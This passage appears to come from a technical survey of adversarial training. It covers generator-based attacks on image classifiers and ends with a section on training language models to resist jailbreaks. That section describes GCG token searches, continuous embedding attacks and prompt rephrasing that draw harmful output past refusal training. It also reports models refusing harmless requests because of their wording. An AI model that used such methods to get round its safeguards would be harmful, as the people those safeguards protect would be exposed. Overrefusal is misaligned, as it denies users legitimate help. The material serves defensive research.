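Updating the attacker first and then the defender prevents the growth but doesn't lead to the solution. The first round ends at $(0.89, 1.1)$, with a squared distance of 2.002, and it stays between 2.00 and 2.21 in every later round. The equivalent in adversarial training would be a generator that keeps moving to the classifier's latest weakness while the classifier repairs one weakness and reopens another.

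### A penalty on the generator's gradient

Hamm and Mehra's remedy starts from the full derivative of the defender's loss, which includes the effect of the generator's response to changes in the classifier. The usual update ignores this effect. It matters in joint training because the generator has usually taken only a step or two since the classifier last changed, so it is not at a maximum.

To estimate it, they replace the fully trained generator with one that takes a single further step:

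$$\phi^*(\theta) \approx \phi + \eta_\phi \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $\theta$ is $\eta_\phi$ times a matrix of second derivatives. The full derivative then becomes

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} + \eta_\phi \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta\,\partial\phi}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}$$

By the chain rule, the last term is the gradient with respect to $\theta$ of $\frac{\eta_\phi}{2}\|\partial F/\partial\phi\|^2$. The classifier can therefore minimise

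$$F(\theta,\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}\right\|^2$$

with $\gamma = \eta_\phi$. Hamm and Mehra call the added term a sensitivity penalty, because it discourages weights at which a small change in the generator would raise the loss sharply.

For $f = uv$, the attacker's slope is $u$, so penalising the square of that slope means the defender minimises $uv + \frac{\gamma}{2}u^2$. With $\gamma = 1$, the defender's slope at $(1, 1)$ is 2. Simultaneous updates with step size 0.1 lead to $(0.8, 1.1)$, and the squared distance from the origin falls from 2 to 1.85.

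The penalty is closely related to a method for training GANs from *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). In unrolled training, the minimising player computes its loss after the opponent's next step or steps and differentiates through them. With one step, the classifier would minimise $F(\theta, \phi + \eta_\phi\,\partial F/\partial\phi)$, which to first order is

$$F(\theta,\phi) + \eta_\phi\left\|\frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}\right\|^2$$

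This is the sensitivity penalty with twice the derived weight, because unrolling also includes the direct effect of $\theta$ at the updated generator.

| Update rule for $f = uv$, steps of 0.1 | Squared distance after one round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 2.02 | Grows by 1% per round |
| Attacker first, then defender | 2.002 | Stays between 2.00 and 2.21 |
| Simultaneous, penalty of weight 0.1 | 2.002 | Stays between 2.00 and 2.21 |
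| Simultaneous, one attacker step unrolled | 1.98 | Shrinks by about 1% per round on average |
| Simultaneous, penalty of weight 1 | 1.85 | Shrinks by about 9% per round on average |

The second and third rows match because the penalty with its derived weight has the same first-order effect as updating the attacker first. For a developer who already follows step 4 of the procedure, adding the penalty helps much only if its weight is well above the generator's learning rate. Hamm and Mehra set the weight to 1, a thousand times the learning rate of their attack network, although Adam's rescaling makes that comparison rough. Any benefit in their experiments therefore probably comes from strongly favouring classifier weights where the generator can barely increase the loss any further, rather than from a more accurate derivative.

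Wang and Yu used the same penalty with a weight of 0.01 on every dataset. They avoided computing second derivatives by taking the classifier's gradient twice, once with the current generator and once after moving the generator a tenth of a normal step. The difference between the two gradients, divided by the length of the move, approximates the penalty's gradient.

The best evidence that the penalty can replace extra steps comes from GANs, where the discriminator is the maximising player and the penalty applies to the image generator. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (Munk, Harvey and Wood, 2020) measured the distance between generated and real images with a standard score, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, two discriminator steps per round with the penalty scored 14.5 and five steps without it scored 15.0, a difference within the variation between runs. On MNIST, one step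 with the penalty scored 28% better than five steps without it. The penalty made no significant difference in preliminary tests with two other types of GAN.

Too large a weight can destabilise training, so Munk and colleagues suggest choosing a new weight for each update. Their rule keeps the weight at or below 1 and the penalty's gradient no longer than the original loss's gradient.

The penalty can be zero even when the generator is weak, because the generator's gradient is also zero when its tanh outputs are saturated or when it is stuck at a harmless attack, like the one in the worked example that pushed both points away from the boundary. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the classifier to weights where this happens. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) describes the same problem with a related penalty, which can attract training to points that are not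 solutions of the original game.

### Hamm and Mehra's experiments

Hamm and Mehra compared joint training with repeated rounds of attack and retraining. Their perturbation limits apply to pixels scaled from −1 to 1, so a limit of 0.2 equals 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

In the 80 rounds of retraining on MNIST, each new classifier mainly resisted the attack it had just trained on. Later rounds could also undo the resistance gained in earlier ones. At a perturbation limit of 0.4, the classifier from round 80 had 3.1% error under a fresh FGSM attack, but 68.8% under the attack from round 1. On CIFAR-10, at a limit of 0.05, the classifier from round 40 had 34.8% error under that round's attack and 58.8% under a fresh one.

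They then updated the classifier continuously against FGSM, with and without a penalty on the input gradient. At a limit of 0.2, the highest error under any FGSM attack in the comparison was 8.5% with the penalty, 15.7% without it, and 13.1% after 80 rounds of retraining. At 0.4, it was 22.1% with the penalty, 35.5% without it, and 68.8% after retraining. At 0.3, however, the error was slightly higher with the penalty (14.4%) than without it (13.0%).

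A learned attack broke all of these classifiers. Hamm and Mehra trained a new attack network, with three layers of 300 units, against each finished classifier. The table gives the MNIST error under that attack.

| How the classifier was trained | Limit 0.1 | Limit 0.2 | Limit 0.3 | Limit 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 69.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 80 rounds of FGSM and retraining | 78.6% | 100% | 88.7% | 100% |
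| Continuously against FGSM, with penalty | 49.8% | 95.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Against an attack network, plain alternation | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 89.7% |
| Against an attack network, with penalty | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 36.4% |

Hamm and Mehra conclude that learned attacks and gradient attacks are different classes, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the 95.6%. Their error tables contain only single-step gradient attacks, and a classifier that resists FGSM often fails against PGD, a multi-step gradient attack. The results show that resistance to FGSM gives little protection against a generator, but they don't show that a generator finds perturbations that a longer gradient search would miss.

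The last two rows compare the penalty with plain alternation. Both methods almost completely stopped a new attack network up to a limit of 0.3, and the difference was large only at 0.4. Under FGSM at 0.4, the penalised classifier had an error of 7.9%, compared with 33.4% for plain alternation, although neither classifier had trained on gradient attacks.

This advantage disappeared on CIFAR-10. At limits from 0.05 to 0.08, the error under a new attack network was between 23.9% and 26.6% with the penalty and between 23.8% and 25.8% without it. Under FGSM, the error was above 72% for both methods at every limit. An ordinary classifier's error under FGSM was 76.6% to 82.3%, so training against the attack network gave almost no protection against a single gradient step.

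The attack network's weakness on CIFAR-10 probably explains the difference between the datasets. Against an ordinary MNIST classifier at a perturbation limit of 0.1, the network caused an error of 69.7%, while FGSM caused 44.6%. On CIFAR-10 at 0.05, the network caused only 50.4% and FGSM caused 76.6%. A penalty can help make the classifier robust to the generator's next step, but not to perturbations the generator can't produce. Hamm and Mehra proposed training against whichever of several gradient-based and learned attacks is strongest at each step, but left this for future work because of the computation it needs.

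### Replaying old attacks and restarting the generator

Forgetting and stuck generators have more direct remedies than a penalty. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) uses two of them while training an ImageNet classifier against a generator of random pixel noise. The aim was robustness to common corruptions such as blur and snow, rather than to the worst perturbation of each image.

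Half of each batch was clean, 30% carried noise from the current generator, and 20% carried noise from saved earlier versions so that the classifier would not forget how to handle them. On a benchmark of 15 types of corruption, accuracy was 51.1% with the saved versions and 48.9% without them. When the noise corruptions, which most resemble the training data, were excluded, accuracy was 47.7% with the saved versions and 46.5% without them. Clean accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary classifier.

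Rusak and colleagues also paused training every third of an epoch to replace the generator with a new one, trained from scratch against the current classifier. They call this step crucial but don't report results without it. Restarts took little compute because their generator had fewer than 1,000 weights. A developer with a large image generator would have to restart less often, or keep several generators and restart one at a time.

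### What convergence proofs cover

The strongest guarantees require losses with a simple shape. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) update the classifier and a stored perturbation for each image together, without solving the inner problem at every step. They prove that the method converges on average to a saddle point if the loss is convex in the weights and strictly concave in the perturbations. The step sizes must also shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

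Deep networks do not satisfy the convexity and concavity assumptions, as Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge. Their version for deep networks also shrinks some of the steps exponentially, so the sum of those steps is finite, which violates another condition of the proof. A generator moves the problem further from the theory, because even a loss that is concave in the perturbation is generally not concave in the weights of the network that produces the perturbation.

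Other results drop these assumptions but apply only near an equilibrium. They depend on the Jacobian, the matrix describing how each player's update direction changes with either player's weights. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, small enough steps lead to the equilibrium. For $f = uv$ the real parts are zero, so the players circle.

*The Numerics of GANs* (2017) proposes consensus optimisation, which makes these real parts negative by penalising both players' gradients. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* explains that the method converges locally for small learning rates if the Jacobian at the equilibrium is invertible. The proof allows non-convex losses, but it doesn't directly cover Hamm and Mehra's penalty, which is added only to the classifier's loss and penalises only the generator's gradient.

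Ordinary networks can also violate the condition on the Jacobian. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Equilibria therefore form continuous families instead of isolated points, and the Jacobian is not invertible unless another term in the objective, such as weight decay, changes under this rescaling. A proof of local convergence also doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because if the generator is too small, training can converge to a classifier that PGD breaks.

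### Warning signs in the logs

Without a general guarantee, developers have to detect failures from measurements during training. Large swings in the loss are the easiest sign to see. When *The Numerics of GANs* trained a GAN on CIFAR-10, both players' losses fluctuated strongly under alternating updates but stayed almost constant under consensus optimisation. Training can also fail with steady losses if the generator is stuck, as Wang and Yu's was before they gave it more steps.

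| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Both losses keep swinging without settling | The updates are circling | Add or strengthen the gradient penalty, or unroll a generator step |
| The generator's loss stops rising, but rises again when the classifier is frozen | The generator is lagging | Take more generator steps or raise the generator's learning rate |
| A newly trained generator reaches a much higher loss | The old generator is stuck | Replace it and restart generators regularly |
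| The loss under saved older generators rises | The classifier is forgetting earlier attacks | Mix their perturbations into each batch |
| The generator's gradient is near zero, but PGD finds a much higher loss | Saturated outputs, or too little capacity | Check how many pixel values are at the limit, then restart or enlarge the generator |
| Clean accuracy rises while accuracy under PGD falls | The classifier has learned to neutralise the generator | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings |

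To check the classifier with a new generator, the developer should freeze a copy of the classifier, train the new generator on it for a fixed number of steps, and compare both generators on held-out images. If the new generator is weaker, it may need more training. Several random starts also help, because a single new generator can get stuck too. Rusak and colleagues trained four new generators against their final classifier and measured how much noise each needed to cause an error. The median Euclidean size of that noise was 95.4 on average, compared with 15.7 for an ordinary classifier and 31.8 for one trained on Gaussian noise.

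## Using a generative model to define the allowed inputs or supply the data

The generators described so far learn to raise a classifier's loss within a limit on pixel changes. A generative model that imitates real images can instead define which inputs the attacker may choose, or supply extra images for an ordinary attack to modify.

### Searching over codes

Let $z_x$ be the code, a short list of numbers, from which the generative model $h$ produces the image closest to the original $x$. If the attacker may move the code by at most $r$, the set $Z(x)$ is a ball around $z_x$, and the inner problem becomes

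$$\max_{\|z - z_x\| \le r} L(\theta, h(z), y)$$

The usual way to solve it is PGD on the code instead of the pixels:

1. Find $z_x$ by gradient descent on the distance between $h(z)$ and $x$.
2. Run $h$ on the current code, run the classifier on the result, and compute the loss.
3. Carry the gradient back through the classifier to the image, and then through $h$ to the code.
4. Move the code uphill and return it to the ball of radius $r$ if it has left.
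5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then train the classifier on the final image.

By the chain rule, the gradient in step 3 is $J^\top \nabla_x L$, where the matrix $J$ gives the rate at which each pixel value changes with each number in the code. Each step therefore requires an extra forward and backward pass through $h$, but the search has far fewer variables, sometimes fewer than ten.

A two-pixel example shows how this changes the attack. Let $h(z) = (z, z)$, and let the true label be "bright" when the average of the two pixels is positive and "dark" when it is negative. A classifier answers "bright" when its score, $6x_1 - 4x_2$, is positive. At the image $(0.4, 0.4)$ the score is 0.8. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can reach $(0.3, 0.5)$, where the score is −0.2 and the answer is wrong. An attacker who can change only the code, also by up to 0.1, can lower the score only to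 0.6, at $(0.3, 0.3)$. No code fools this classifier, because its score on $(z, z)$ is $2z$, which always has the right sign.

Changing the code by 0.5 gives the image $(-0.1, -0.1)$, which has a score of −0.2. The loss under the original label is high, but the classifier is right because the image is now dark. A small pixel limit rules out such cases by assumption, but a search over codes needs some other protection against them.

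If the true maximum over codes is below $\log 2$, no image that $h$ can produce from the allowed codes will fool the classifier, even if the image is very far from $x$ in pixels. But the guarantee excludes anything $h$ cannot produce, including $x$ with one pixel slightly altered. The excluded region is enormous. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that natural CIFAR-10 images of one class vary along about 10 dimensions, while the images that an ordinary network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. A classifier can therefore be right about everything a generator produces and still give confident, absurd answers almost everywhere else.

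### Searching for pairs of images

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, avoid the need for labels by letting the attacker choose two codes. The attacker looks for two generated images that are nearly identical but draw very different outputs from the classifier. With $f_\theta$ for the classifier's output probabilities and $\mu$ for a weight between 0 and 1, the objective is

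$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{\|h(z)-h(z')\| \le 2\tau + 2\epsilon} L\left(f_\theta(h(z)), f_\theta(h(z'))\right) + (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The $L$ in the first term is the cross-entropy between the two outputs, $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean length of a perturbation, and $\tau$ is the distance within which $h$ can reproduce any real image. The bound on the distance follows from the triangle inequality. A real image $x$ is within $\tau$ of some generated image. An altered version $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so it is within $\tau + \epsilon$ of a generated image. The path from the generated image near $x$, through $x$ and $x'$, to the one near $x'$ has length at most $\tau + \epsilon + (\tau + \epsilon)$.

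According to the paper, protecting all such pairs therefore also protects real images. This follows only if the classifier also gives $x'$ nearly the same output as the generated image next to it. Closeness alone doesn't guarantee this, because adversarial examples exist precisely when nearby images get different outputs. In the two-pixel example, $(0.3, 0.5)$ is close to the generated image $(0.4, 0.4)$, but the classifier gives them different outputs.

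In their MNIST experiment, Jalal and colleagues combined the search with PGD training, starting from a PGD-trained network. In each round, they found 50 pairs of codes, took one gradient step to bring the outputs of each pair together, and then ran five more epochs of PGD training. The results below come from about ten rounds, and all networks were trained with the perturbation's length limited to 1.5.

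| Attack on test images | PGD training | TRADES | With pairs of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, length up to 1.5 | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| PGD, 100 steps, length up to 2.5 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

The network in the second row loses surprisingly little accuracy when the limit rises by two thirds, dropping one point while the other networks drop 14 and 23. Real robustness could explain this, but misleading gradients could also make PGD fail, and the comparison includes no other kind of attack. The two kinds of training also had to be balanced carefully, because with too many generated pairs the classifier overfitted to artefacts of the generator and could end up guessing at random on real images.

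Defense-GAN defends a classifier by replacing each incoming image with the nearest output of a generator. An earlier attack had reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 55%. Jalal and colleagues reduced it to 3%, under the same limit on pixel changes, by searching the generator's codes directly.

### Learning which changes are realistic

A generator of whole images has no built-in rule for which outputs count as versions of the same original. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn that rule from pairs of images, each consisting of an original and a version of it after some real change, such as fog or different lighting. They use a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the pair into a code, and its decoder $h(z, x)$ rebuilds the changed image from the code and the original. After training, the perturbation set is

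$$S(x) = \{h(z, x) : \|z\| \le r\}$$

with the codes shifted and rescaled for each image so that one ball suits them all.

Wong and Kolter propose two tests of such a set on pairs held out from training. The first measures the distance between the real changed image and the closest output from any allowed code, which should be small. The second measures the probability that random codes give the real changes, which should be high. For a set of common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 0.005 with the best code and 0.029 with random ones. They also prove that an autoencoder trained well enough passes both tests, but note that real autoencoders may not reach the limits in the proof. Neither test checks labels, and a set that is too large can pass the first, since the set of all images would have zero error.

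The CIFAR-10 experiment used 12 blur, weather and digital corruptions at their highest severity. Half of the real corruptions had codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2. The last two columns give accuracy under a gradient search over codes within those radii.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Unseen corruptions | Attack, $r = 3.9$ | Attack, $r = 10.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
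| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On pixel attacks ($\ell_\infty$) | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| On the corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| On random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| On the worst codes found | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

Most of the improvement came from using the generator. Training with random codes beat training on the corrupted images in every column. Searching for the worst code made almost no difference to average accuracy but added 12 points under the widest attack. In the last two columns, the same model defined both the training set and the attack, so those results measure robustness to the learned set, not to every real corruption.

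The advantage over real data didn't carry over to a second task, labeling the materials in photographs of indoor scenes. The dataset has about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Under the widest attack, training on the worst codes gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training on the real photographs. Under ordinary changes of lighting, training on the real photographs was more accurate, at 45.2% compared with 41.7% for the worst codes.

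Matched pairs, such as photographs of the same street sign in sunshine and in a blizzard, are often unavailable. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, need only two unmatched collections, such as sunny signs and snowy signs. They train an image-to-image translation network to turn images from the first collection into plausible members of the second. A code of eight numbers controls details such as the amount of snow. Their objective has the same form as equation 2.1 and reduces to it when the "model" simply adds a perturbation to the image.

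They tried three ways of using the codes. The first draws several random codes and trains on those with the highest loss, the second trains on all the random draws, and the third runs a gradient search. The table gives accuracy on real or simulated images from the second collection, without any attack. SVHN contains house numbers, and the other two datasets contain traffic signs.

| Shift | Ordinary training | PGD training on pixels | Worst random draw | All random draws | Gradient search |
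|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brightness | 30.5% | 36.2% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, brightness | 40.3% | 34.7% | 50.4% | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 53.0% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 50.9% | 72.5% | 70.0% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 62.3% | 75.2% | 73.7% | 75.3% |

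PGD training on pixels helped little or did harm, as expected, because snow is far outside an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Gradient search was the best method on only three of the seven shifts. Random draws cover the space fairly well when there are eight numbers to choose, and a test of average accuracy does not specifically measure performance on the worst case. The first two methods may also be more similar than described, because the "worst" draw in the published pseudocode is the one with the highest total loss over a whole batch, and these totals vary much less than the losses of single images.

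The learned changes also carried over to harsher conditions and new objects. Robey and colleagues trained a generative model on light snow, and a classifier trained with it recognised 70.7% of signs in the heaviest snow, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training that included labelled images of light snow. On ImageNet, they learned each change from ten classes and applied it to fifty others. Accuracy rose from 26.9% to 53.0% on brightened images and from 8.7% to 24.6% in fog. But AugMix, which needs no generative model, reached 29.1% in fog.

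### When the generated image has the wrong label

A generator of whole images can easily change an image's correct label, for example by turning a 4 into a 9, whereas adding snow to a traffic sign rarely turns it into a different sign. The risk is greatest when there is no original image to stay close to. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from people, whether or not it resembles an image in the dataset.

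They produce such images with a GAN that receives a class label $y$ along with the code. Starting from a random code $z^0$ with $m$ numbers, they search for a code that minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(t \mid h(z, y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0\right) - \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid h(z, y))$$

The first term pushes the attacked classifier towards a wrong label $t$. The second keeps the code near its random starting point, so that different starts lead to different images. The third keeps the image recognisable as class $y$ to $c$, an auxiliary classifier trained with the GAN. This term substitutes for human judgement, and it works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes.

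Song and colleagues therefore had five crowd workers label each image, with the option of rejecting it as not belonging to any class, and took the majority label. On real MNIST digits, the majority label matched the official one 99.6% of the time. They then generated 1,000 images per digit against each of two classifiers with certified robustness. The classifier's label differed from the intended digit on every image, but the workers' majority label matched the intended digit on only 86.6% and 88.8% of them. For the digit 1, agreement fell to 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of the apparent classifier errors on that digit occurred because the generator had failed to produce a recognisable 1.

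Such a check has to use images that the attack selected, because an attack disproportionately selects mislabelled images. An image that is really a 9 but is labelled 4 counts as a successful attack whenever the classifier correctly answers 9. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs have the wrong label, and the classifier is wrong on 2% of the rest. About a third of the outputs on which the classifier and the label disagree are then mislabelled. If training reduces the classifier's real errors to 0.1%, that share rises to about 91%, so as the classifier improves, more of its "adversarial" training images train it towards the wrong answer.

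After the human check, the attack still succeeded on 85.2% of attempts against the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had trained only on pixel changes of up to 0.3. The best published pixel attack within that limit succeeded on 10.4%. An ordinary network of the same design classified 95.1% of the successful images correctly, so most of them exploited weaknesses particular to the robust network.

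A generated image can have the correct label and still look unrealistic. In one comparison, workers shown a generated image next to a real digit picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces sorted by gender partly because workers find datasets such as CIFAR-10 more ambiguous. Human checks are therefore hardest to run on the kinds of image where a generator's labels are least certain.

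*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) replaces the search over codes with a trained generator. The method trains an ordinary GAN, then retrains a copy to fool a particular classifier while keeping each output close to what the original GAN produces from the same code. The retrained generator made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, compared with at least two and a half minutes for Song and colleagues' search. Against one PGD-trained MNIST network, its success rate was 91.4%, compared with 5.9% for PGD. That rate counts every disagreement with the intended label as a success, and the group judged realism by looking at samples instead of collecting votes, so an unknown share of the successes may be images that don't match their intended label. Their theoretical argument for realism also applies only as the copy approaches the original GAN, which leaves the copy less room to change images to fool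 the classifier.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) trains the GAN and the attack together by adding a reward for misclassified outputs to the usual GAN loss. The reward depends on the class requested from the generator, so this method must also assume that the output belongs to that class. The paper tests this assumption empirically.

Searching for pairs of codes avoids the need for explicit labels, but it doesn't guarantee that both images in a pair should get the same label. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Jalal and colleagues' search often found images with features of both genders, and the two images in a pair could differ in a small but meaningful way, such as facial hair. Training the classifier to give both images the same output made it less confident near the boundary between classes. After training, 22% of the pairs found by a new search still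 received different labels, compared with 57% before. Some of these differences may be correct, because two similar images can belong to different classes.

### Generated images as training data

A generative model can also help without changing the attack, by narrowing the gap in robustness that PGD training leaves between training images and new ones. Jalal and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network eventually resisted every attack on the training images, but its robust accuracy on test images stayed at about 90%. Liu and Hsieh's *Rob-GAN* examines the same gap on CIFAR-10 by measuring the length of the input gradient. The gradient settled at a low level on training images but kept growing on test images throughout training, because the classifier had become flat around the images it had seen and steep between them.

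More images would fill in those spaces, and a generator can supply them. Liu and Hsieh's objective adds a second average, over labelled images from the generator's distribution $\mathcal{D}_h$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_h}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

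PGD solves the same inner maximisation in both terms. With this addition, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a strong attack rose from 29.6% to 36.4%.

Rob-GAN also trains the generator and the classifier together. The classifier doubles as the GAN's discriminator, and PGD perturbs the real images before the discriminator receives them. Liu and Hsieh report that the GAN then converged three to seven times faster. They argue this is because a generator can fool a fragile discriminator with tiny changes, as an attacker would, but has to improve its images to fool a robust one. In this joint stage, they removed generated images from the discriminator's classification loss because classifying bad images gave the discriminator uninformative gradients. Wrong labels are therefore a concern in this role too, although the attack no longer searches for them.

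The generator can be a model other than a GAN, and it can be trained separately from the classifier. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. Sampling from it is slow, but a developer can generate and label the images once, before adversarial training starts, and reuse them for any classifier.

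A generator trained on the same CIFAR-10 images as the classifier adds no new photographs. What it adds is an estimate of how images vary between the ones in the dataset, and the benefit depends on how good that estimate is. Let $A$ be the set of labelled images on which some perturbation in $S$ fools the classifier. Then

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}[A] \;\le\; \Pr_{\mathcal{D}_h}[A] + d(\mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}_h)$$

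where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set. If an attacker can fool the classifier on 30% of generated images and the distance is 0.1, the attacker can fool it on at most 40% of real ones. Nobody can measure this distance well for images, and it may be close to 1 even when the images look convincing, so the case for generated data rests on measured gains like Rob-GAN's.

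The inequality also assumes that $A$ contains every image an attacker could exploit, including those that the training attack misses. Adding more data does not help find them, because a search that is too weak to reveal an error on a real image is just as weak on a generated one. Each generated image in a batch also needs its own search.

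## Applying the objective to language models

A language model gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, built up one token at a time:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that draws a harmful response anyway. Equation 2.1 can describe training against jailbreaks, but the inner search, the loss and the perturbation set all have to change.

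### What changes with text

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to those numbers. But a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any token. An attack on text therefore has to search over combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token strings to add to a prompt. The standard attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to guide the search but still has to test many candidates.

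The aim also changes, from keeping the same label when an image is slightly altered to avoiding harmful output whatever the prompt. An adversarial prompt can therefore differ in meaning from the prompt it started from. But a model can meet this aim by refusing every request, much as the small MNIST networks trained on PGD gave every image the same label. The objective therefore needs another term that rewards useful answers to harmless requests.

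No simple distance measure can define the set of prompts an attacker may use. A request keeps its meaning when translated, even though nearly every token changes, and adding the single word "not" can reverse it. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that models trained to resist heavily optimised attacks can still fail when someone rephrases the request in the past tense or translates it.

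### Perturbing the embeddings

Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over tokens by perturbing the embeddings directly. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, add a perturbation $\delta_i$ to the embedding of each token in a harmful prompt, and limit its Euclidean length:

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i\}$$

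They set $\epsilon$ relative to the average size of a model's embeddings, with values from 0.05 to 0.1. The perturbed prompt no longer corresponds to any text, but ordinary gradient steps now work.

Each training example has a harmful prompt $x$, a harmful response $y^-$ and a safe refusal $y^+$. The attack takes ten steps to raise the probability of $y^-$. The defender then minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x+\delta)$$

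together with an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations. The defender lowers both parts of $L_{\text{adv}}$ but the attacker raises only the first, so this is a bilevel problem, and Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly justify holding $\delta$ fixed during the update. Xhonneux and colleagues left an attack on the refusal term for future work. They also developed a variant, CAPO, that trains the model to prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ while staying close to the original model, which makes the harmless conversations unnecessary.

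R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks, needs 2,570 forward and backward passes for each adversarial example, while the continuous attack needs 20. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. The robustness from continuous training also carried over to attacks in real text. On Zephyr-7B, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt succeeded on 40% of behaviours after R2D2 and 10% after continuous training. Fine-tuning with CAPO's loss but no perturbations brought no gain, so the attack was essential. Training with a one-step attack worked about as well as with ten steps, although one-step training often collapses on images.

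*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain this transfer using the theory of in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in the prompt. The direct evidence for the transfer is thin. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they computed it from only four models.

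They also found that training can make a model refuse a request because of its wording. The harmful prompts in their dataset were mostly commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please", and it responded to harmful requests in the same way. Their own models also did this, but less often.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

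Hu and colleagues trace such failures to the training prompts. Continuous training searches thoroughly around each prompt, but the prompts come from a small, fixed dataset. This training therefore handles the inner maximum in equation 2.1 well but approximates the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ badly. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), adds generated prompts to improve the approximation. The similarly named adversarial distributional training of Dong and colleagues is a different method, which spreads out the perturbations of each image.

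Let $q$ be the distribution of natural prompts and responses. The prompts that matter are those likely to come before a harmful response, so the group samples in two steps. They draw a harmful response $y^-$ from a dataset, and then a prompt from $q(x \mid y^-)$. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and gives responses to prompts, not the reverse. A diffusion language model learns the joint distribution of prompts and responses, so a developer can fix the response and have the model fill in a prompt. With $p_{\text{diff}}$ for this model's distribution, the objective is

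$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y^-}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y^-)}\left[\max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta, x+\delta, y^-, y^+)\right] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

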